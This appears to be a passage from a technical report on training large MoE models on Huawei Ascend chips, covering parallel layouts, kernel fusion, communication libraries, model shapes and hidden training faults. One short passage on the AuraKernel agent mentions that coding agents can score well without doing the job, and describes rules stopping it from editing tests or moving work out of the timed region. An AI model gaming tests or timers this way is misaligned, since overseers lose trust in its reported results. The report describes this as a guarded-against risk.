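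The training setup still used eight pipeline stages but adopted virtual pipeline parallelism, which gives each chip several small, non-adjacent groups of layers instead of one large group. Chips wait less because each piece of work is shorter and the next stage can start sooner.

The team considered and rejected DualPipeV, a schedule derived from DeepSeek's work on NVIDIA clusters. DualPipeV overlaps the exchange of tokens between experts with computation, but that exchange was only 14.5% of communication time here. It also keeps two parts of the model on every chip, which would have roughly doubled the memory for parameters and gradients when memory use had already reached 51.7 to 54.6 gigabytes per die.

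### Overlapping work with the host processor

Each group of accelerators has a host, an ordinary server processor with its own, much larger memory. The team moved the optimizer's records to that memory. For each parameter, the optimizer keeps a precise 32-bit copy and two running averages of past gradients. At 4 bytes each, these three values take up about 19 terabytes for V4-Pro, enough to fill the memory of 300 dies.

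Moving the records to the host frees that memory, but they have to return to the chip for every update. A simple version of this method fetches the records, updates the parameters and sends the records back, leaving the chip idle during both transfers. The team's version splits the records into chunks, so that while the chip updates one chunk, the next is being fetched and the previous one is being sent back. Programmers use the same technique, double buffering, on a much smaller scale inside an Ascend kernel.

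The freed memory also increases speed, because the chips can process more text at a time and keep more intermediate results, which leaves less to recompute in the backward pass. In the profile, several forward kernels ran exactly twice as often as their backward counterparts, which suggests that the chips were recomputing their results. If a step repeats the entire forward pass, the chips do about eight FLOPs per active parameter and token, but only six count towards the MFU, so the MFU cannot exceed 75% even on perfectly used hardware.

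Another delay came from the MoE layers. The program cannot set up the exchange of tokens until it has the number going to each expert, and the chips were idle during that wait. Every token also passes through a shared expert regardless of routing, so the team moved the shared expert's computation into this gap, which required no new kernel.

### Fusing small kernels

The remedy for the long tail is kernel fusion, which removes most of the memory traffic and leaves the arithmetic unchanged.

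V4-Pro's activation function, a variant of SwiGLU, shows how large the effect can be. It takes two halves of an array, *a* and *b*, clips both at a limit *L*, and multiplies them after passing *a* through a smooth gate:

output = a′ × σ(a′) × b′, where a′ = min(a, L), b′ is b clipped to between −L and L, and σ is the sigmoid function

In eager execution, the forward pass of this formula took six kernels per call. The backward pass took thirteen, because PyTorch built arrays of limits, compared every number with them, stored the true-or-false results, selected values and joined the halves together again. Yet the gradients have short formulas. With *g* as the incoming gradient, the one for *a* is:

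gradient of a = g × b′ × (σ(a′) + a′ × σ(a′) × (1 − σ(a′))) if a ≤ L, and 0 otherwise

The team wrote one AscendC kernel for the forward pass and one for the backward pass, and checked the backward kernel against PyTorch's automatic gradients, including for values right at the limit. They did the same for two other parts of the model, rotary embedding and hyper-connections. Rotary embedding encodes each token's position by rotating pairs of numbers. Hyper-connections carry information past each layer in four parallel streams instead of the usual one.

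| Part of the model | Kernels per step, before → after | Time in seconds, before → after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-connections, entering a layer | 14,336 → 8,064 | 1.29 → 0.43 | 3.0× |
| The same, backward pass | 21,504 → 17,920 | 1.91 → 1.02 | 1.9× |
| Hyper-connections, leaving a layer | 7,168 → 3,584 | 1.71 → 0.62 | 2.7× |
| SwiGLU variant, forward pass | 5,376 → 896 | 1.48 → 0.17 | 8.9× |
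| SwiGLU variant, backward pass | 5,824 → 448 | 0.81 → 0.25 | 3.3× |
| Rotary embedding, forward pass | 14,208 → 2,176 | 1.42 → 0.61 | 2.3× |
| Rotary embedding, backward pass | 15,744 → 2,176 | 1.60 → 0.45 | 3.5× |
| All of the above | 84,160 → 35,264 | 10.2 → 3.5 | 2.9× |

Some of the waste came from small details in the Python code. One instruction in the hyper-connections converted the data from 16-bit to 32-bit format before normalising it. This doubled the bytes each later kernel had to move, in a part of the model already limited by memory speed. The team kept the data in 16 bits while moving it and converted it inside the vector core, where the extra precision mattered. Conversion time in the hyper-connections fell from 413 milliseconds to 14. The program also recalculated the same table of sines and cosines for the rotary embedding at every step, so the team stored the table.

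Four of the hyper-connection kernels already gave correct results in Triton, but rewriting them in AscendC greatly improved their performance. A team that stopped once its ported Triton code passed the tests would miss these gains. The forward pass of one normalisation went from 2,307 microseconds to 309, mostly because of a change in tiling. The Triton version had split the work into 4,096 small blocks, which suits an NVIDIA chip that runs thousands of threads, while the AscendC version used 48 larger blocks, each covering several rows. In another kernel, the vector unit went from computing 17% of the time to 86%.

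### Tuning the large kernels with AuraKernel

Fusion does not help with a kernel that is already one large unit, such as the backward pass of sparse attention. For such kernels, Li and colleagues built AuraKernel, an AI agent that rewrites them and measures the results on real Ascend chips.

AuraKernel starts with the tiling. The slowest stage of a kernel's pipeline sets its speed, so the agent looks for the tile sizes and buffer settings *p* that fit the chip's buffers and make that stage as fast as possible:

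minimise over p: max(T_load, T_buffer, T_multiply, T_write, T_scalar)

The terms are the times for loading data from main memory, moving it between on-chip buffers, multiplying, writing results and calculating addresses. The team measured the chip's speed at each stage over many array shapes so the model could predict these times in clock cycles. For ordinary matrix multiplication, which Huawei had already tuned, better tiling alone cut the running time by 6.55%. The solution also identifies the slowest stage, so the agent does not waste attempts on the others.

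A language model then proposes changes to the code. The system compiles and tests each version, and times it only if its results are correct. A new version has to be at least 2% faster to replace the current best, since smaller differences could be measurement noise. When a series of changes stops yielding improvements, the agent goes back to an earlier version and tries something else. It also records which changes helped kernels with similar symptoms.

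Coding agents can score well without doing the job, so the team set rules against this. AuraKernel can read the correctness test but not edit it, and it may not move work out of the timed part of the program.

AuraKernel's sparse attention kernel relies on the finding that neighbouring tokens select almost exactly the same entries. The old kernel handled one token at a time and fetched those entries again for each. The new one handles several tokens together and reads the whole compressed record in order, masking out the entries each token did not select. The backward pass became 1.21 to 1.24 times faster for sparse attention and 1.16 to 1.21 times faster for the lightning indexer.

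Reading every compressed entry may work less well on long texts. The team's fine-tuning runs used texts of 8,192 tokens, which fourfold compression reduces to at most 2,048 entries. Each token uses up to half of these, so reading them all wastes little work. A text of 65,536 tokens would have up to 16,384 entries, but each token would still use no more than 1,024, so most of the reading would be wasted.

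The agent's most impressive number is a normalisation kernel that became 11.9 times faster. But the effect of any speedup depends on how much time the kernel took in the first place. If a kernel takes a share *f* of compute time and becomes *s* times faster, then:

new compute time ÷ old compute time = 1 − f + f ÷ s

The backward pass of sparse attention took 16.86% of compute time, so speeding it up could not save more than that. Making it three times faster would cut compute time by about 11% (1 − 0.1686 + 0.0562 = 0.888). Because communication took as long as computation, the whole step would shorten by only about half that percentage. AuraKernel's actual speedup of this kernel saves about 3% of compute time.

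### What the fixes were worth

The team tuned the layout first, then the work shared with the host, then the kernels. Their kernel timings allow a rough estimate of how much each step contributed to the rise from 11.67% to 34.22%.

Fusion saved 6.7 of the 39.8 seconds of compute time, and the faster attention and indexer kernels saved about 4% more, for a total of about a fifth. A step would become about 1.1 times as fast if communication took as long as before, or 1.25 times as fast if communication and waiting shrank in proportion. The MFU before the kernel work would then have been between 27% and 31%, or a little lower, since this estimate leaves out some smaller kernels that AuraKernel also tuned. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the parallel layout and the overlap with the host. The June announcement fits this, because 金融界 reports an MFU above 30% at a time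 when the key training kernels were only 14% more efficient.

Kernel speedups alone are a poor measure of a team's progress. A team with ordinary kernel programmers but a good understanding of its cluster might get most of the way to 30%. Going beyond that takes kernel work, and each overall gain is smaller than the speedup of the individual kernel.

The team describes the 34.22% as a maximum ("up to") in its conclusion, so the figure may not be the average over a whole run.

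The evidence on long-run stability is much thinner than the evidence on speed. The run that the team presents as its stability test used the smaller V4-Flash, on eight servers with 128 NPUs, as Huawei calls its AI chips. The team gives each NPU 64 gigabytes of memory, so these are dies, and the test used only 64 packages. (The same question arises over the 1,000 chips that James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports for V4-Pro. They could be 1,000 packages or 500.)

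In the 800-step stability test, the program never skipped a step or produced an invalid number. Each step covered 128 texts of up to 8,192 tokens, so the whole run processed at most 840 million tokens. Most steps in DeepSeek's pre-training of V4-Flash used 75.5 million tokens, so the test processed at most as many tokens as about 11 of those steps. The result is good evidence that the software was not obviously broken, but it gives little reason to believe the software could run for two months on thousands of chips.

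The trained V4-Pro gives indirect evidence of correctness. Its average score on operations research problems rose from 70.16% to 77.33%, and it did not get noticeably worse at general tasks. Badly wrong gradients would probably have damaged the model, but small errors might not show up in such a short run, especially because post-training changes the parameters only slightly.

Li and colleagues plan to publish their optimised AscendC kernels, so other teams won't have to repeat all of this work, and the next open-source recipe for the 910C could start well above 11.67%. The release matters especially for older chips, which DeepSeek's TileKernels does not support.

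### What a field study of inference adds

In June 2026, Feng wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were struggling with training, which is far more complex. A month later, Yu showed that inference could also take a lot of work. He ran two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on one server with 16 Ascend 910 chips. He used one to grade the answers of 20 other language models and tested the other, which could also process images, on standard benchmarks. Both eventually gave correct results, but he had to change the source code of the vLLM Ascend plugin in twelve places.

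Most of the faults came from combinations of features that nobody had tested together. The plugin's developers had run the text model without pipeline parallelism, but the image version needed two pipeline stages to fit in memory. In one case, the plugin failed to reserve memory for sparse attention when the model could also handle images, so the server started normally but crashed on the first real request. In another, the plugin merged the model's parallel streams at the boundary between the stages, which corrupted the output without an error message.

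Yu also had to turn off several features that would have made the system faster, including a fused kernel for sending tokens to experts and a form of parallelism that splits up the text. He ran the image version in eager mode because the software warned that compiling the model as a graph could exhaust the memory or make the program hang if it captured too many batch sizes.

Under sustained load, kernels sometimes tried to access nonexistent memory addresses, which crashed the process. The error codes did not reveal the cause. A separate program checked the server every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary.

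Of these problems, missing or faulty kernels would affect training most, because training relies on CANN's operator library even more than inference does. Crashes would also be more disruptive in training than in inference, because one failed chip can stop all the others, while a failed inference server delays only its own users.

Weak graph compilation mainly slows training. Without a compiler that fuses operations automatically, PyTorch produces the many small kernels that the Shenzhen team had to remove by hand. Compiler support may be improving. The V4 Flash port on GitCode includes a script that compares the speed of compiled and uncompiled versions of a hyper-connection function, apparently one that the Shenzhen team fused by hand. If the compiler could also handle the backward pass, future teams could skip much of that work.

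The gaps in the plugin matter less for training, since training programs use MindSpeed or similar software instead of vLLM. The exception is reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which the model generates many answers and learns from their scores. An inference engine has to run throughout this process, so its faults affect the training run. Untested combinations are likely to be a problem in MindSpeed too, because a large MoE model needs several kinds of parallelism at once. Other findings hardly apply to training, such as the inference server slowing down when it handled more than about four streams of requests.

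Yu deliberately chose difficult models, used a single server and expected later versions to fix several of the faults. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the inference framework it uses for its own services on Ascend chips. Teams running DeepSeek's models on recent Ascend chips may therefore avoid many of the plugin's problems.

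## Fitting the model and its communication to the cluster

The Shenzhen team started from a finished model, so it could change how the chips divided the work but not the model itself. A laboratory that trains from scratch can also choose the number of layers, their width and the number of experts to suit its chips and the links between them. Huawei described doing this at scale on Ascend with Pangu Ultra MoE in May 2025, as did China Telecom with Xing 4 in November 2026. Both teams put much of their effort into communication, which took about half of all kernel time in *SLAI T-Rex*.

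### What a communication library has to do

Large training runs rely mainly on four collective operations.

| Operation | Result | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| All-reduce | Every chip has the sum of all the chips' data | Summing gradients when each chip has a full copy |
| Reduce-scatter | Each chip has one part of that sum | Summing gradients when each chip stores only part of the model |
| All-gather | Every chip has the pieces that the others held | Rebuilding a layer whose parameters several chips share |
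| All-to-all | Each chip has sent different data to every other | Sending tokens to their experts and back |

The usual way to carry out an all-reduce is to arrange the chips in a ring. Each of the *n* chips cuts its data into *n* pieces and passes one piece at a time to its neighbour. In the first *n* − 1 steps, the chips add their own numbers to the pieces they receive, until each chip holds one piece of the complete sum. In another *n* − 1 steps, they pass the finished pieces around. Each chip has then sent 2(*n* − 1) pieces, so:

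time = 2(n − 1)/n × data size ÷ bandwidth

NVIDIA's NCCL test program uses the same factor to convert measured times into bandwidth. *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?*, a question on the company's developer forum, quotes the relevant code.

With many chips the factor is close to 2, so summing 20 gigabytes of gradients over links of 50 gigabytes per second takes about 0.8 seconds, or 1.6 seconds if the library reaches only half the bandwidth. If each step also has 10 seconds of computation and the chips do nothing else during the exchange, reaching only half the bandwidth lengthens the step from 10.8 to 11.6 seconds and reduces throughput by about 7%.

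Overlapping communication with computation can remove most of that loss. The backward pass produces gradients one layer at a time, so the chips can sum the gradients of the last layers while still computing those of the earlier ones. In the example, the backward pass takes about two thirds of the 10 seconds, which is long enough to hide nearly all of either exchange.

On Ascend, communication kernels run mainly on the vector cores, according to *StrataCL* (2026), so overlapping communication with computation makes them compete with the vector work that already limits many training steps. *UBEP* (2026), which describes a redesigned library for exchanging tokens between experts, found that half of a chip's vector cores are enough to saturate its links. In earlier kernels, the cores went through each phase together, and the faster ones waited at every barrier. UBEP has most cores send tokens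 while the others calculate and send the token counts.

The ring formula also omits the time needed to start each transfer. A ring of 4,096 chips needs 8,190 steps, and *RHD*, a page in Huawei's HCCL documentation, calls the ring too slow at about that size. It describes an alternative, recursive halving-doubling, in which each chip exchanges data with a series of partners at increasing distances. The standard form of this method takes 24 steps for 4,096 chips. But the method sends extra data when the number of servers is not a power of two, so Huawei then recommends it only for small amounts of data. According to Huawei's *Algorithm Overview*, HCCL picks an algorithm automatically within a server and offers several for communication between servers.

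The library also has to account for the different speeds of the connections in the cluster, because if it treated them all alike, it would send much of its data over the slowest. A CloudMatrix 384 system has 12 racks of four servers with eight chips each, connected by two levels of switches. Two dies in the same package have their own link of up to 540 gigabytes per second. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes three separate networks: a fast one that joins all the chips and host processors in the system, a second for the chips alone, and a third to the rest of the data center. The bandwidth between two such systems, which Huawei calls SuperPoDs, is roughly a tenth of the bandwidth inside one.

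A port can lose half its bandwidth without any error message. In *HyperParallel-FSDP*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter MoE model on 16 Ascend dies with PyTorch's standard method for spreading parameters over chips. Most buffers that PyTorch passed to HCCL were not a multiple of 512 bytes long, and all-gathers on them reached 51 gigabytes per second, compared with 102 for the rest. PyTorch also spent 0.45 seconds per step packing data into the buffers and unpacking it again.

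Their replacement sends each parameter directly from where it is stored. The time chips spent waiting for communication fell from 0.92 to 0.26 seconds per step, and throughput rose by 42%. Alignment accounts for only part of these gains, because the new version also fetched parameters one layer ahead, which the old one did not.

The quality of other companies' communication libraries can vary widely. *HiCCL* (2024) compared a portable library with those of three chip makers and found it 1.15 times as fast as NVIDIA's, 1.55 times as fast as AMD's and 12.1 times as fast as Intel's, though the Intel test used a pre-production supercomputer with early software. NVIDIA's library, NCCL, can also be a bad fit for an unusual machine. On a cluster that DeepSeek built with cheaper connections between the chips, NCCL summed gradients at 1.6 to 4.8 gigabytes per second, while DeepSeek's replacement reached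 6.3 to 8.1 (*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, 2024).

A communication library can be fast at one operation and slow at another. *HetCCL* (2026) tested a new library on NVIDIA chips and measured 97.4% of NCCL's bandwidth for all-gather but only 59.1% for all-reduce. SPCL (2025), a research group at ETH Zurich, pointed out that even NCCL takes expertise to tune, because it is poorly documented and its speed depends on the choice of algorithm, protocol and transport.

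None of these figures is for Huawei's library. The most encouraging precedent for it is Meta's library, also called HCCL. *HCCL* (2026) reports up to 940 gigabytes per second, out of a theoretical 1,000, on chips Meta designed, as long as the data stayed within one group of closely connected chips. Huawei also designs its chip, network and library together, so nothing about a domestic accelerator rules out a fast library.

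### Pangu Ultra MoE

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (Huawei's Pangu Team, 2025) describes a model with 718 billion parameters, of which 39 billion are active for each token. The team reached an MFU of 30.0% on about 6,000 Ascend chips, up from 18.9% on about 4,000 before it optimised the software.

The team chose the model's shape before training it. They settled on 256 experts after experiments with 20-billion-parameter models, in which 256 gave clearly better results than 64 or 128, and 512 were hardly better than 256. The engineers then simulated how about 10,000 shapes would run on the Ascend 910B, adding up the predicted time for every computation, transfer and memory access under different ways of dividing the work. The real model later took 17.2 seconds per step, against 15.5 in the simulation. This error matters little for ranking designs if it affects them all alike, but it would make an estimate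 of a cluster's output too high.

The best design had 61 layers and trained nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical one with 66, probably in part because its layers fit the pipeline more evenly. The pipeline had 16 stages with two groups of layers each, or 32 groups in all. The first 30 groups held two layers each, the 31st held the last layer and an extra one that learns to predict one token further ahead, and the final group computed the output and the error. With 66 layers, some groups would have needed a third layer, and the rest of the pipeline would have had to wait for them.

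Other dimensions also had to suit the chip. The cube core multiplies 16-by-16 blocks of numbers, so the team made the sides of its matrices multiples of 256, which still divide into whole blocks after a 16-way split. The 256 experts also divide evenly among the 32 groups of chips that shared them, unlike the 240 experts in some of the simulated designs.

The team split the all-to-all, which sends tokens to their experts, into two stages. In the ordinary version, each token may be sent between servers up to eight times, once for each of its experts. In the hierarchical version, chips in matching positions on four servers first share all their tokens, so each token is copied between servers three times. Each server then keeps the tokens its own experts need and distributes them over its faster internal links. With more than nine servers, this method would send more than eight copies of each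 token between servers, exceeding the ordinary version's maximum.

The chips hid 95% of this and other communication behind computation by working on the forward pass of one small batch and the backward pass of another at the same time. Pipeline bubbles remained. For a pipeline with *p* stages, *v* groups of layers per chip and *m* small batches per step, the idle share is:

bubble = (p − 1) ÷ (v × m + p − 1)

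The team says using two groups per chip cut the bubble from 18.98% to 10.49%. The formula gives the same values for 16 stages and 64 small batches, so the team probably calculated them rather than measured them.

To save memory, the team recomputed only a few large but cheap intermediate results, such as the keys and values used in attention. It moved others to the host processor's memory until the backward pass needed them. The gains from all these changes are cumulative:

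| Change added | MFU | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9% | |
| Selective recomputation and swapping to the host | 21.9% | 15.8% |
| Overlap of communication and computation | 24.3% | 11.1% |
| Less waiting for the host processor | 28.2% | 16.0% |
| Fused kernels | 30.0% | 6.4% |

The intermediate MFU values are calculated from the team's percentages. Kernel fusion helped least, but the team already had fused kernels for attention and normalisation from an earlier model. The largest gain came from fixing the host processors, which had been submitting work too slowly. The team removed points where chip and host waited for each other, bound training processes to particular processor cores and queued work further ahead.

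Training an MoE model is also delayed because the chips that hold popular experts get more tokens and the other chips wait for them. The team predicted which experts would be busy and moved them between chips during training, which raised the MFU by 10% in relative terms.

The 30.0% MFU is hard to reconcile with the cluster's throughput, though. The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second. At six FLOPs per active parameter, that is about 56 TFLOP/s per chip, which is 30% of a peak of only about 190 TFLOP/s. A 910B has 20 to 24 AI cores, depending on the variant. If they are as fast as the cores on a 910C die, which has 24 according to *StrataCL* and 25 according to Xue and colleagues, the 910B's peak should be between about 300 and 380 TFLOP/s, and the MFU would be 15% to 19%. The six-FLOP count leaves out attention and the extra prediction layer, which explains some of the gap,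 but the team states neither its counting rule nor the peak it assumed. An analyst who combined the 30.0% with the rated peak and the six-FLOP rule could overestimate the tokens processed by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

### Xing 4 and MindSpore HyperParallel

China Telecom trained its Xing 4 series of models on Ascend with MindSpore. The main model has 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, and the company pre-trained it on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards, according to *TeleChat to Xing4* (Xingchen AGI Lab, 2026). By the draft agreement's measure, those cards are equivalent to about 6,300 H100s.

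The laboratory compared two shapes for this model.

| | Layers | Size of each expert | Experts per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper version | 60 | 1,536 | 6 |
| Wider version (chosen) | 45 | 2,048 | 8 |

Both versions have 256 experts in most layers, and their experts contain almost the same number of parameters in total, because 60 layers with experts 1,536 wide match 45 layers with experts 2,048 wide. The wider version trained about 10% faster. Every layer requires work that the cube cores cannot do, such as normalising the data, choosing experts and moving tokens, and the 45-layer version does this a quarter less often. Its experts also use larger matrix multiplications, which suit the cube cores. Each token is still sent to experts about the same number of times over the whole model, but in fewer and larger exchanges.

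China Telecom had used this idea before. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous series as shallow and wide, a design chosen partly because fewer layers leave smaller pipeline bubbles.

For Xing 4, the laboratory replaced the pipeline with fully sharded data parallelism. The pipeline had mainly served to save memory, which sharding also does. Each chip stores a slice of every layer, and the chips rebuild each layer with an all-gather just before they need it, then discard the full copy. No chip waits for an earlier stage, but the chips exchange parameters in every layer, which would be far too slow across thousands of chips on ordinary links.

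MindSpore HyperParallel, the training system behind Xing 4, keeps those frequent exchanges inside one SuperPoD. Each SuperPoD has its own complete copy of the model, spread over its chips, and only gradients travel between SuperPoDs. The system combines these gradients into large messages and waits for them once, at the end of the backward pass, so a slow link does not delay each layer.

The laboratory tested this on 1,024 chips.

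| Arrangement | Time per step | Throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline with four stages | 36.4 s | 1.00 |
| The same, with two groups of layers per chip | 34.2 s | 1.06 |
| No pipeline, parameters sharded within a SuperPoD | 31.8 s | 1.14 |

The abstract of *TeleChat to Xing4* reports a 16.1% gain in throughput from removing the pipeline, but the gain calculated from these times is 14.5%. The gain is only 7.5% over the better of the two pipelines, the kind Huawei and the Shenzhen team used.

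The gain might be even smaller in ordinary pre-training. The test used texts of 262,144 tokens and only 16 per step, so each pipeline had at most eight small batches to work on. By the formula above, the simpler pipeline was idle at least 27% of the time. With 64 small batches, as in Pangu Ultra MoE, a four-stage pipeline with two groups per chip would be idle only 2% of the time, leaving little to gain. However, a model that needs 16 stages would lose more time to bubbles than one that needs four.

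Xing 4's optimizer, Muon, created a communication problem because it adjusts each weight matrix as a whole and needs all of it in one place. DeepSeek-V4 also uses Muon, but most optimizers adjust each parameter separately and work equally well on slices of a matrix. In the simplest version of Muon, every chip that holds a slice rebuilds the full matrix and repeats the same calculation. The laboratory instead assigned each matrix to one chip, which collects the slices, does the calculation once and sends the results back. This shortened the step from 31.8 to 28.9 seconds.

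In separate tests by the laboratory, two further changes shortened it to 26.9 and 24.5 seconds respectively. The first used spare memory to keep the results that would take longest to recompute. The second ran the backward pass of the attention indexer layer by layer, so the chips did not have to store its intermediate results until the end of the step.

*TeleChat to Xing4* does not report the full run's MFU, number of tokens or duration. The test is a weak substitute. At 31.8 seconds per step, each chip performed about 13 TFLOP/s by the six-FLOP rule, or 3.5% of the peak of a 910C die. The rule ignores most of the kind of work done in that test. In the forward pass of one profiled layer, attention and its indexer took 64% of the computing time. The figure would be much higher with shorter texts, but the laboratory does not say by how much.

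Sun and colleagues, who include several of HyperParallel's developers, do report MFUs, though for other models. On 64 packages, a dense model of about 7 billion parameters reached 48.0%, compared with 35.7% when they used Megatron-LM's standard data parallelism. An MoE model with 505 billion parameters reached only 19.1% on 384 packages. (Both figures assume a peak of about 353 TFLOP/s per die. With the 379 that Xue and colleagues list, they would be 44.7% and 17.8%.)

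In the larger run, the chips spent 31.4% of each step waiting for communication. Exchanging tokens between experts took 19.5% of the step, and the optimizer's communication took 7.8%. Gathering parameters and summing gradients, the part that HyperParallel was designed to speed up, took only 2.9%. Even if the engineers hid all communication, the MFU would rise only to about 28%, because the chips also recomputed nearly every layer to save memory and much of the remaining work was not matrix multiplication.

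Sun and colleagues took these measurements with PyTorch, and the core of HyperParallel runs on both PyTorch and MindSpore. So although Xing 4 shows that MindSpore can support a large run, it is not evidence that a team needs MindSpore to get the same speed.

### Waiting for the slowest server

A collective operation cannot finish until the last chip has joined it. The host processors that give the chips their instructions also load data, write logs and run monitoring programs. If one of these tasks occupies a processor when it should be issuing instructions, that server's chips start late and thousands of others wait.

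The Xingchen laboratory dealt with this through CPU pinning and core isolation. Pinning restricts each training process to its own processor cores, so the processes do not compete for them. Isolation moves system services, logging and most hardware interrupts to cores that no training process uses. Together they raised throughput by 1–2% on 512 cards and 5–10% on 8,192.

The gain grows because a larger cluster is more likely to contain a late server. Suppose each server independently has a 0.1% chance of being delayed in a given step. With eight cards per server, a 512-card cluster has 64 servers, and at least one is late in 6% of steps. An 8,192-card cluster has 1,024 servers, and at least one is late in 64% of steps. A test on a few dozen servers would therefore rarely show these delays.

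The size of the gain also depends on how badly the servers were set up before. Liu and colleagues used similar methods on the previous series, in tests on up to 4,096 chips, and reported gains of 10–15% on large configurations, more than the later team gained on twice as many cards. The Xingchen laboratory planned to test pinning and isolation separately, in six combinations, but published only their combined effect.

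Liu and colleagues also found that their Ascend chips kept slowing down in the middle of MoE training runs. To save power, the chips lower their clock speed when operations stay very short for a while, a pattern the power management treats as idleness. MoE training triggers this because it has many short operations around each exchange of tokens. A firmware change raised throughput by 25–30% on 4,096 chips, more than Xing 4 gained from either redesigning the model or removing the pipeline. Much of the team worked at Huawei. An outside laboratory might not have found the cause, and could hardly have changed the firmware without the company's help.

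Changing how the servers control access to their memory added another 3–5%. Before that, routine monitoring queries had been slowing the training processes down.

### What designing around the chip costs

Both teams moved away from the proportions that earlier research recommended. To narrow its search, the Pangu Team used a rule of thumb that relates a model's width *d*, the number of values it uses to represent each token, to its number of layers *L*:

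ln d = 5.039 + 0.0555 × L

For Pangu Ultra MoE's width of 7,680, the rule gives about 70 layers, and the model has 61. For Xing 4's width of 4,096, it gives 59, almost exactly the depth of the version that the laboratory rejected in favour of one with 45 layers. Researchers fitted the rule to older, dense models, so it is only a rough guide for MoE models. Still, both teams chose fewer layers than the rule gives, which suited the chip.

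It is hard to tell whether this made the models worse. The Xingchen laboratory says the wider version preserves quality but publishes no comparison of the two versions. Pangu Ultra MoE, which has slightly more active parameters than DeepSeek-R1, scored about as well on most of the benchmarks Huawei chose. That makes a large loss of quality unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one, because the two models also differed in their training data.

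In one case the Pangu Team did measure how a faster method affected the model. Training runs faster if each expert processes only a fixed number of tokens and skips the rest, because no chip then gets far more work than the others. In a 20-billion-parameter model, this noticeably raised the training loss, more so with 256 experts than with 64. At 718 billion parameters, about 8% of tokens would have missed an expert, compared with 6% in the small model. The team decided to process every token and accept the extra waiting.

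A well-chosen shape is also tied to a particular cluster. Pangu Ultra MoE's 61 layers suit a pipeline with 32 groups, but this advantage disappears if newer links make the pipeline unnecessary. Xing 4's arrangement relies on the fast network of a SuperPoD, so a cluster of older, ordinary 910B servers would probably have to go back to pipelines and their bubbles.

Some of the expertise is becoming easier to obtain. Liu and colleagues built a tool that chooses how to divide a model among the chips by estimating memory use and speed for many arrangements. For a 438-billion-parameter model on 4,096 chips, it took half a day, where specialists had needed a week. Its arrangement was only 0.3% faster than the best one the specialists had found by hand, so the tool saved labour but little chip time. Someone still has to choose the model's shape before the tool can divide it.

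Only a team that trains a model from scratch can choose that shape. A team that continues training an existing open model, as the Shenzhen team did with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has to keep that model's layers, experts and type of attention, and can adjust only the software around them. Huawei picked Pangu Ultra MoE, which reached 30.0%, from 10,000 candidates because it ran well on Huawei's chips. A model designed for other hardware would probably start lower.

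## Checking that the port trains correctly, and what coding agents add

A port can reach a high MFU and still produce a worse model than the original program would. To rule this out, a team compares the port with a golden reference, a trusted training program whose results the port must reproduce.

Faults that damage training without stopping it are common even in mature software. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked three training frameworks at Amazon, using five recent models on NVIDIA chips, and found 61 problems, 32 of which produced no error message. At least 16 of these 32 were in runs that had passed a test for stable training. The team first noticed 29 of the 32 by comparing one part of the training with a trusted reference.

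### How a fast port can train wrongly

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 changes nothing. If the program adds the two 1s first, it gets 258. Two chips that divide a long sum differently therefore get slightly different results, even if both work correctly.

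These differences do little harm if they go equally in both directions. *AscSpMM* (2026) compares the output of an Ascend kernel for sparse matrices, which are mostly zeros, with that of a CPU program. The largest errors were +0.19% and −0.21%. The errors grew with the number of terms in each sum, as expected from rounding, and neither sign dominated.

Using a number format that is too coarse can do more damage. In one of Wen and colleagues' cases, the optimizer directly updated weights stored in a 16-bit format, BF16, at a learning rate of 0.000005. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so an update of 0.000005 is lost in rounding. Of the sampled weights that a step should have changed, 92% did not change, yet the loss looked normal. Optimizers usually avoid this by keeping a 32-bit copy of every weight.

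A faulty backward kernel gives wrong gradients even when the model's predictions are right. The JuZhou team had to repair operators that affected gradients on Hygon chips. Code outside the kernels can also make gradients wrong. When Wen and colleagues split DeepSeek-V4-Flash eight ways, some of its normalisation weights received eight times their proper gradient because the program summed the same gradient across the chips twice.

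Fast ports also overlap communication with computation, so if an exchange finishes too late, a chip may read an incomplete buffer and compute with old or partial numbers. *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes transfers to storage that left data incomplete because the program did not wait for them properly. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (2025) describes a fault with a similar effect, in which the program cleared a whole buffer of gradients after an exchange, including some it had not yet processed. Engineers who write in AscendC schedule transfers by hand, so they can make this kind of mistake inside a single kernel too.

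### Why some faults stay hidden

Engineers watch the loss, the gradient norm (a single number for the overall size of the gradient) and downstream tests, meaning benchmarks of what the trained model can do. The typical signs are these:

| Fault | Loss curve | Gradient norm | Downstream tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different order of summation | Fluctuates around the reference | Nearly the same | No consistent difference |
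| Precision slip | Normal at first, may flatten or explode later | Often normal until late | Lower if updates were lost |
| Faulty backward kernel | Right at the first step, then drifts | Wrong from the first step if the fault affects enough parameters | Often lower |
| Late exchange | Drifts or jumps, and may differ between identical runs | Occasional spikes | Depends on how often it happens |

The loss can keep falling despite wrong gradients, because a step in roughly the right direction still reduces the error. In one example from Wen and colleagues, a program swapped the rows and columns of one matrix in every expert when loading OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48. The loss then fell, and the run passed the stability test, which did not compare the loss with a reference value.

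The gradient norm combines billions of parameters, so a fault that affects a few thousand may barely change it. Adam, the most common type of optimizer, makes some faults even harder to see because it divides each gradient by its recent typical size. A gradient that is always eight times too large therefore leads to nearly the same update as a correct one.

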